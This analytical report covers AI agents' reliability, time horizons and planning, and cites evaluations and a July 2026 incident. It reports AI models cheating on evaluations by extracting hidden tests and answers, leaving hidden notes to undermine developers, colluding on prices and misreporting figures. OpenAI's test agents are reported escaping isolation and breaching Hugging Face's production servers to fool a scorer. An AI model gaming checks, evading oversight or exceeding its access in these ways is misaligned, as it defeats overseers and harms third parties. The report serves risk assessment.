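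The time-horizon scale is uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the tasks and had used an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

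When Tang spoke to NBC News in June 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes on METR's current task suite. A multi-day operation by an agent working alone was far beyond both horizons. Tang's point about reliability was well supported at the time, but it has become weaker since, as the best 80% horizon had risen to about three hours by spring 2026.

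### The half-life model

To know how an agent will do on tasks much shorter or longer than its horizon, one needs the shape of the curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possible shape. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work that a task contains. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, success falls off in the way a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon, T₅₀, is the agent's half-life:

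P = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The horizon for a success rate q is T₅₀ multiplied by ln q / ln 0.5, which is about 0.32 for a success rate of 80%, 1/7 for 90% and 1/69 for 99%. An agent with a T₅₀ of 16 hours would therefore succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes.

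If a task consists of many steps and failing any one of them ruins the whole, as in the formula pⁿ, the hazard rate should be constant. Ord concluded that a good fit to a constant hazard rate would therefore suggest that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rates declined more slowly. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours, where a constant hazard rate would have given about 6%.

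Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, lists more recent horizon measurements, taken from METR's data file on 6 October 2026. To test the half-life model, the table compares these measurements with the values the model gives.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the hazard is constant | 80% horizon from the fitted curve (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 min | 49 min (21–105) |
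| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 min | 54 min (24–109) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 min | 66 min (32–132) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 min | 90 min (52–159) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 min | 70 min (27–170) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 336 min | 186 min (96–402) |

METR commits only to a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview. Even starting from 16 hours, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours, compared with 3 hours 6 minutes on METR's curve. That difference is within the margin of error for this model. But the half-life model is too optimistic for all six models, and its prediction for Claude Opus 4.6 falls well outside the interval. These aren't six independent tests, because the models attempted the same tasks. Both horizons also come from one fitted curve, so the 80% figure is not a separate measurement. Still,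 the half-life model was also too optimistic for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's original data, predicting an 80% horizon of 19 minutes when the actual figure was 15.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve called a Weibull distribution. Its extra parameter, k, is 1 if the hazard is constant and below 1 if the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a k of about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. At k = 0.6, agents do better on very long tasks and worse on short ones than the half-life model implies. The 80% horizon is then about 0.15 of the 50% horizon, which is closer to most of the values in the table.

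Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a falling hazard in curves of this kind cannot show that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has survived the early part of a task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard is constant within every task, yet the average success rate is 75% on one-hour tasks, 62% on two-hour tasks, 47% on ten-hour tasks and 44% on twenty-hour tasks. The curve flattens because the agent almost always fails the long hard tasks, so nearly all its remaining successes are on easy ones.

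Zhao uses repeated runs of the same task to separate the two explanations. If differences between tasks account for the flattening, repeated runs of one task should mostly agree. In METR's data they agree often enough that Zhao finds no model whose hazard clearly declines within a task. For the five strongest models in METR's older dataset, the hazard appears to rise, as it would if errors built up. In the newer dataset, nine of ten leading models show the rising pattern in the main analysis, but none do when Zhao keeps only tasks with measured human times.

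Zhao's preprint relies on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. AI assistants did much of the derivation, though Zhao reports checking the proofs. Even a rising hazard could just mean that longer tasks are harder per minute. Researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths, with deliberate errors inserted, to settle whether agents recover from mistakes. METR's horizon data include no such experiment.

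The dispute matters most at high reliability. If an agent's 50% horizon is 16 hours, its 99% horizon is about 14 minutes with a constant hazard and about 50 seconds on a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. The type of curve METR uses fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

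### Where the measurements run out

METR's test has become too easy for the strongest models. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so it cannot measure these models precisely. Its estimate for Mythos Preview has a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

Cheating is a separate difficulty. In its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in the same setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

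Sol's 50% horizon depends heavily on how METR treats these runs. It is about 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) if METR counts them as failures, 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) if it discards them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. From other evidence, including scores that OpenAI supplied, it judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

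Cheating also makes it less clear what counts as reliable. A company that asks an agent to make its software pass a set of tests might see "success" every time from an agent that reads the answers. Under METR's strictest count, the agent is failing, even though it is getting very good at defeating a safeguard. The 11.3-hour figure may therefore be too low for assessing harm, since an attacker would accept forbidden strategies. Sol was not the first model to cheat. Metavert reports that a METR study covering February and March 2026 found that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

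METR has published no horizon for the models that followed. Early in 2026, a METR staff member guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that agents would exceed a 100-hour horizon on software tasks like METR's by the end of the year. The post argues that agents had already done better on some very long projects than their measured horizons suggested. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a shorter horizon, roughly 15 to 40 minutes, for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. That estimate is for the model answering without first writing out its reasoning, so it is weak evidence about an agent that can reason at length and use tools.

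### The Princeton study of reliability

A time horizon combines how many tasks an agent can do with how dependably it does them. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tried to measure dependability by itself. They split the four parts of reliability described earlier (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) into twelve metrics and applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

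Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline and can issue refunds and change bookings. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions. Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools, and made tools fail at random 20% of the time. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was in its answer.

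The researchers average the consistency score described earlier, (2p − 1)², over all tasks, which distinguishes agents that have the same success rate. Consider an agent that always solves two of four tasks and never solves the others. It succeeds half the time overall and scores 1. Another agent solves two tasks in three of five runs and two in two of five. It also succeeds half the time, but it scores only 0.04. (An early preprint of the study misstated this calculation, so scores quoted from it may differ.)

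Overall reliability rose only slightly over two years of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Consistency stayed low in every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of attempting a task, so their runs differ more. Across runs, agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order. They handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded.

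Recent models did become better calibrated, meaning that when an agent reported 80% confidence, it was right closer to 80% of the time. They also broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity before changing a booking. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and serious violations were rare. But on GAIA, agents got no better at telling which of their own answers were wrong, and some of the newest got worse. A calibrated agent can still have this problem. For example, an agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to check.

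The study covers a narrow range of work, and Rabanser and colleagues tested each benchmark with only one scaffold. A language model judged the rule violations and could have made mistakes. Where they could, the researchers also switched off the usual randomness in how models produce text, which may make agents look more reliable than they are in practice. The findings fit METR's result that models have become much more capable, but their 80% horizons are still many times shorter than their 50% horizons.

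### When an attacker can try again

Low consistency is a serious defect in an agent that handles refunds, but it matters less to a criminal who can rerun the agent for a few dollars. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

But the attempts have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same task often aren't. METR reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model solved about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, ten attempts at each task would solve about two-thirds of all the tasks, and further attempts would add almost nothing. With an even chance on every task, ten independent attempts would solve almost all of them. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of METR's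 sets of repeated runs, every run ended the same way, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

An attacker can get round this by changing the target. A thief whose agent can break into only 1% of small firms gains nothing by attacking the same well-defended firm a hundred times, but can expect about ten successes from a thousand different firms. Fraud already works this way. So large-scale harm doesn't always need a long time horizon. METR points out that solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, and the same is true of a thousand one-hour frauds.

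Retrying single steps helps even more than repeating the whole operation. If the agent that gets each step right 95% of the time can make one independent second attempt whenever a step fails, both attempts fail on only 0.25% of steps, and its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 95%. A human attacker can make these retries possible by watching the agent, saving its progress and sending it back to the last point at which everything worked.

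For some kinds of harm, retries are much less useful:

- The victim may notice a failed attempt. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time and each failure leads to discovery half the time, the attacker eventually succeeds with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), which is about 46%. If only one failure in ten leads to discovery, the figure is 81%.
- A mistake may destroy the opportunity. An agent that corrupts the files it was supposed to steal, or locks the account it was using, cannot go back a step.
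- The chance may come only once, as with a payment that a company makes on a particular day.
- The attacker may be unable to tell which attempt worked. A successful login is obvious at once, but forged accounts may look convincing until an auditor reads them.

These limits most constrain an agent acting alone against its operator's wishes, which seems to be the case Tang had in mind. Its failures appear in the operator's logs, and the operator can switch it off. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported it, since this suggested that OpenAI would catch worse behaviour too. But METR also warned that if later models showed far less misconduct, they might have learned to avoid detection. An agent working against its operator must be highly reliable both in carrying out its plan and in hiding it, so Tang's condition is a real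 obstacle for it, though a much smaller one for a criminal with many targets, cheap attempts and little risk of being caught.

### Harm by success and harm by failure

In all these cases the agent does harm by carrying out a harmful task, which is the only kind of harm Tang's statement covers. An agent can also do harm by making a mistake in a legitimate task, such as refunding the wrong customer. Better reliability makes such mistakes rarer, but it also makes harmful tasks easier to carry out.

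Harm from agents' failures depends mainly on how often agents act, how many of their errors are destructive, and whether anything stops those errors. Suppose a company gives an agent 10,000 tasks a month and it completes 99% of them correctly, leaving 100 failures. If one failure in a hundred destroys something important, the company suffers one such loss a month on average, even though its agent is far more reliable than those in the Princeton study. At a 90% success rate, it would suffer ten. The Replit deletion was a destructive failure of this kind.

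Engineers who build dangerous machinery have much stricter standards. Rabanser and colleagues mention that American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and that the highest industrial safety grade requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent meets the industrial standard would take about 300,000 runs without a dangerous failure, while METR's evaluations use six runs per task.

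Nobody can show that agents are this reliable, so their safety depends on human review and on limits to what they can do. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts without review. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted account. Separate software that the agent cannot override should enforce its permissions. An agent that can only draft refunds will produce as many wrong ones as an agent that can issue them, but a person has a chance to stop them before they are paid.

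Better agents may not cause fewer accidents, because people give more work and wider permissions to agents they trust. If agents make destructive errors a tenth as often per action but take twenty times as many unreviewed actions, accidents double.

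## How well agents plan and carry out operations of many stages

When Tang made his statement in 2025, the most direct evidence about planning came from Apollo Research's tests of an early version of Claude Opus 4. The model tried to undermine its developers, but its attempts would probably have failed in practice. In one attempt, it left hidden notes for later instances of itself, according to NBC News. Anthropic, quoted in The Stack, also cited the model's "lack of coherent misaligned tendencies" and poor ability to act autonomously.

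The hidden notes show how far an attempt can be from a workable plan. An agent can write a note in one action, but for the note to have any effect, the agent would have to save it somewhere that outlasts the session, and a later instance would have to find it and act on it before an engineer deleted it. An evaluator who finds the note learns that the model will try such things in some circumstances. To learn whether the scheme could succeed, the evaluator needs a different test in which the agent continues until it reaches its goal or fails.

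Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo nevertheless advised against deploying the early version. The advice makes sense because the attempts revealed an inclination, and a later model with the same inclination might be competent enough to succeed. But Tang's point was about execution, and Apollo's findings supported it.

### What planning demands

Suppose a company asks an agent to organise a reunion dinner for 60 former employees on a budget of $4,000. The agent has to choose sub-goals and put them in a sensible order. It should book a hall before it sends invitations, because the invitations must give a date, which depends on when the hall is free.

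Over three weeks the agent will exchange several hundred messages. These may not all fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can process at one time. It therefore needs a record outside the window, such as a spreadsheet of who has accepted, who is vegetarian and which deposits it has paid. If the spreadsheet is out of date when the older messages drop out of the window, the agent may pay the same deposit twice.

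Suppose the hall cancels. The agent could ask one hall after another about the same Saturday, or go back to an earlier decision and change the date. To recover when it gets stuck like this, it has to work out which earlier choice is causing the problem and give up whatever depended on that choice, in this case 35 acceptances. It must also judge when to stop. Getting a quote from a ninth caterer is a waste of time, and if no hall in the city fits the budget, the agent should say so.

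Software can check some of this work, such as whether the deposits add up, but it can't determine whether the guests would prefer a shabby hall in June to a good one in September.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) directly tests how well agents carry out attacks, using simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", represents a company with about 20 machines across four sub-networks. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

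In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had become the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of that model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The latest figures, from July, are in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which AISI wrote with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kimi K3 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

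| Model | Results published | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

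Ten attempts are too few to rank models that are close together. GPT-5.5 had completed only 2 of 10 in an earlier round, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and one that succeeds 6 times could have a rate from about 26% to 88%. The average number of steps completed is a steadier measure, and it rose from 22 for the best model in April to 28.5 for the leading American models in July.

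Mythos Preview's ten attempts in April covered about 220 steps in total. The three complete attacks account for 96 of them, so the seven failed attempts got through about 18 steps each on average. If the agent had been equally likely to fail at every step, with the same 30% completion rate, its failed attempts would have ended after about 12 steps on average. It seems to have handled the early stages dependably and then got stuck at particular obstacles.

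It is hard to tell which ability the obstacles tested. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and modify. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI says such a stall could come from too little skill at the next step or from an inability to sustain a long plan, and that it cannot tell which from the record of steps. On short, separate hacking tasks GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6, but on the range it only matched the older Opus 4.5. This hints that sustaining an operation is a separate ability from completing short tasks, though AISI treats the comparison as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges.

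Its other main range, "Cooling Tower", includes operational technology, the systems that run industrial machinery. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is little guide to its ability to attack machinery. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts in May.

### An undefended network

In April AISI said that the two simulated networks lacked "active defenders and defensive tooling" and had no penalty for actions that would set off a security alert, and in May it called them "undefended". It concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once given access, but it could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

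These omissions make planning easier. An agent on the range can make a mistake and try again, losing only tokens (the fragments of text by which developers measure and price a model's work). In a guarded network, the same mistake might get it locked out. UK AISI and CAISI add that The Last Ones contains "an intentional attack path". Because the designers built a way through, the agent is always right to keep trying. A real intruder doesn't know whether there is a way in, so it has to decide whether a target is worth the effort.

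AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response to incidents, but no title on its blog since then mentions a result from one. In July, the institute reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Some successes may therefore have relied on faults in a simulation that a real company's network would not have. OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of the company Hugging Face in July 2026, but one break-in isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

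Other features of the tests make agents look less capable than they might be. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the cap. An attempt of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so an attacker could afford many attempts on many small firms. To measure the American models' maximum capability, the testers switched off safeguards that are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot planned to release its weights, after which nobody could recall the model.

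Tang's doubt about planning was reasonable in June 2025, but by April 2026 it no longer held for this sort of operation, as long as someone directed the agent to a weakly defended network and gave it access.

### A real shop

The Last Ones gives an agent a fixed goal and at least one route to it, whereas running a shop offers neither. In early 2025 Anthropic, working with the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office to see how it would cope. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, ordered supplies and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. Anthropic gave it tools for keeping notes on balances and cash flow because the shop's full history would not fit in the model's context window.

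The AI agent Claudius lost nearly 20% of its shop's value in about a month, according to Ground News' *Here’s What Happened when AI Was Put in Charge*. It managed many single steps well, such as finding two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk an employee wanted, but it made poor commercial decisions. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It bought metal cubes in bulk after a joke request for one made of tungsten, then sold them for less than it had paid. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

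Claudius also failed to learn from its mistakes. An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when nearly all the customers worked there. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days, even though it had its notes and tools.

One night at the end of March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. By morning it was promising to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which Anthropic's security staff explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

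The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5) ran the business with better tools, including customer records and a display of what each item had cost. Weeks at a loss largely disappeared, and the business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow a procedure that required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The quoted prices went up and the delivery times got longer, but they were realistic.

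A second agent, Seymour Cash, which Anthropic appointed as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled refunds and doubled store credit. Anthropic suspects the shop made money despite it. In one message, it reported revenue of $408.75 for the day and $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000, but understated the remaining gap by $63.55, giving it as $12,287.25. The chief executive had many of the same blind spots as the shopkeeper because both ran on the same model.

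The worst errors of the second phase involved people who were not dealing in good faith, or were just playing:

- Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of 400 pounds of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts.
- When somebody reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage and which it had no authority to offer.
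- An employee claimed without evidence that his whole department had voted for a certain name for the chief executive. Claudius believed this, and then announced that a member of staff called Mihir had been elected to the job.

Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* got much further when they had a machine in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the agents started with $1,000 and ruined the business by buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

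The improvement between the phases is hard to attribute to better planning alone, because Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions together, and its staff had grown tired of haggling. Most customers don't try to trick a shopkeeper, but an agent that handles money in public will meet some who do. Anthropic concludes that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" remains wide.

### A simulated year in business

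Andon Labs also has a simulated version of the task, which is cheaper to repeat. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that Vending-Bench 2 added failed deliveries, customers who demand refunds and suppliers who act against the agent's interests.

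Newer models have kept improving. Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro early in 2026, according to Futurism. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes the latest test, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. Opus 5 ended with the highest average balance, $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would bring in about $63,000 over the year in the solo version. Competition changes what a machine can earn, so the sums are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that agents now find it much easier to stay in business for a year than to run the business well.

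The agents in that test started to coordinate prices once they learned they would be competitors. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The proposal took only one email, but maintaining the cartel would have required each agent to judge whether the others would keep to the agreement.

### Research papers that their judges rejected

The clearest evidence about judgement comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives in use has drifted from the data it was built for. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the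 model and further credit for experiments. One author from each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People stepped in only for things like passwords, a fault in the scaffold and a deadline extension. Most of the colleagues the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

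The failures were largely in skills that planning requires. The agents chose reasonable sub-goals, and the reviewers recognised the opening hypotheses as similar to their own. But within ten hours the agents dropped the most ambitious hypotheses, based on small tests with artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had set aside 42 hours for exploring but settled on a method after five. As the project went on, the agents lost track of instructions they had acknowledged at the start, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

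They were also poor at abandoning dead ends. Each agent could send drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in some fifteen rounds. The reviews included many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, wrote that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Neither agent started again, although both could have handed the problem to a fresh copy of the model.

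Both stopped with less than half of their model budget spent. When the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, the agent made the opposite mistake and used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It also ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and produced no original contribution.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and a software fault repeatedly wiped part of the agents' context. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they could not give up and say so. None of these limitations explains the unspent budgets or the page limits well.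 The same team had earlier seen a similar agent build and release an iPhone app by itself, so the length of the task alone was not the obstacle.

### Where planning is strong and where it is weak

Across these tests, agents plan best when they get automatic feedback on whether each step worked. On the cyber range they either gain access to a machine or don't, and in the research projects the code either ran or crashed. A measurable result at the end helps much less. Claudius could see its exact balance, but could not tell from it which discount had been a mistake or which customer was joking. The research agents received accurate criticism and still went wrong because they could not tell which of many objections was fatal.

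The range and the shop are only loosely comparable, because the shop's agents were older models and their customers were trying to fool them, whereas nothing on the range worked against the agents. The research study is better evidence, since the same agent succeeded at the checkable work and failed at the rest within one week. The study also points out that agents could improve at the rest. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train better research agents. But both papers deserved rejection, so the study cannot show whether the AI reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected anything.

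Several serious harms involve tasks of a kind agents already do well, in which each step gives a quick and clear sign of success or failure. Examples are breaking into a poorly defended network, copying its files, taking over more accounts, wiping machines, and copying the agent's own weights to an outside server. If the network's files held medical records or had no backup, the damage would reach level 4 on the scale used here.

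The other group consists of harms that depend on how particular people react over weeks, such as a long confidence fraud, blackmail of a victim who stalls and bargains, or a criminal business with its own suppliers and customers. Staying hidden in a well-guarded network probably belongs in this group too, even though it looks like a technical problem. Defenders do not tell an intruder that they have noticed it, so the agent may get no sign of a mistake until it has lost its access.

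Many crimes require both technical work and judgement. In extortion with stolen files, for example, an agent can check for itself whether the theft succeeded, but not whether it is negotiating well. A human partner can supply the judgement. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, people chose the targets and left most of the technical work to Claude.

Weak judgement also causes accidents. Claudius was not trying to cheat anyone, yet it came close to making an illegal contract and paying an unlawful wage, and it tried to give away control of the company. Only a few hundred dollars were at stake, but an agent as easily persuaded could do lasting damage if it approved loans or ordered a hospital's medicines. Anthropic required a person to approve every purchase Claudius made.

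## What agents have done to real systems without being told to

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets shared by developers. Later that month, agents that AISI was testing tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. Anthropic found that its models had breached outside organisations during tests. Nobody had told the agents to do any of this, and the systems and people involved were real.

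### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a "flag", a string that proves it got in. Some of the tasks can't be done. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident came from those 198.

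OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it ran them without the filters, system prompts and automatic reviews that it uses in public products. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records. They found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

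The trouble had started in May, during training, when agents that lacked a file they needed began leaving notes for one another on an internal server, which became an improvised message board. By the end of June, agents had administrator control of the server, and on 4 July their activity took it offline. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which wiped the message board, and restarted its tests on 7 July.

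Agents had a new board running the next day. One of them had concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help, and within a few hours more than 50 others had joined. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. The agents left their test environment, reached the internet and moved on to other companies' systems:

- On 9 July they took over a computing environment that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal, and later used it as a base.
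- On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that were lying exposed in public, and posted them on the board.
- On 11 July agents extracted secrets from Hugging Face's production servers and then ran their own commands there. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in.
- By early on 12 July they had spread into more of the company's network and reached private database records and code.

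About 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 production servers, had full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

Hugging Face, the victim, described access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists, and it reported the attack to law enforcement.

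Hugging Face also stopped the attack. A language model that sorts its security alerts had helped flag the intrusion, and the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. By then the attack had lost momentum because a large share of the agents had stopped running early on 12 July, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why they stopped, but think an outside process probably killed them.

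Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, an alert led OpenAI's staff to them. The agents had meanwhile gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible for the break-in when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

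Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines instead. The filters hindered the investigation while the attacking agents faced none, which complicates the usual case for safeguards.

### Why the agents attacked

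Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't simply submit the flags, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed an automated scorer would check the record of their work and reject any flag not obtained through the intended flaw. They spent days looking for a way to fool that scorer. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so submitting the flags would have earned them a perfect score.

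Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. For about 60%, the main motive was to understand the scorer or get its code, and for about 30% it was to find task solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Most agents had several reasons. Of the 100, 97 mentioned the scorer, 89 mentioned solutions or records, and 21 wanted to help other agents.

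OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers, calling it a primary driver. The accounts overlap, since the record of an earlier attempt might show both a solution and how the scorer treated it. But many of the agents were already confident that their task had no solution, so they had little reason to look for one. The investigators' account therefore seems more likely, although they did not have time to check the classifications closely.

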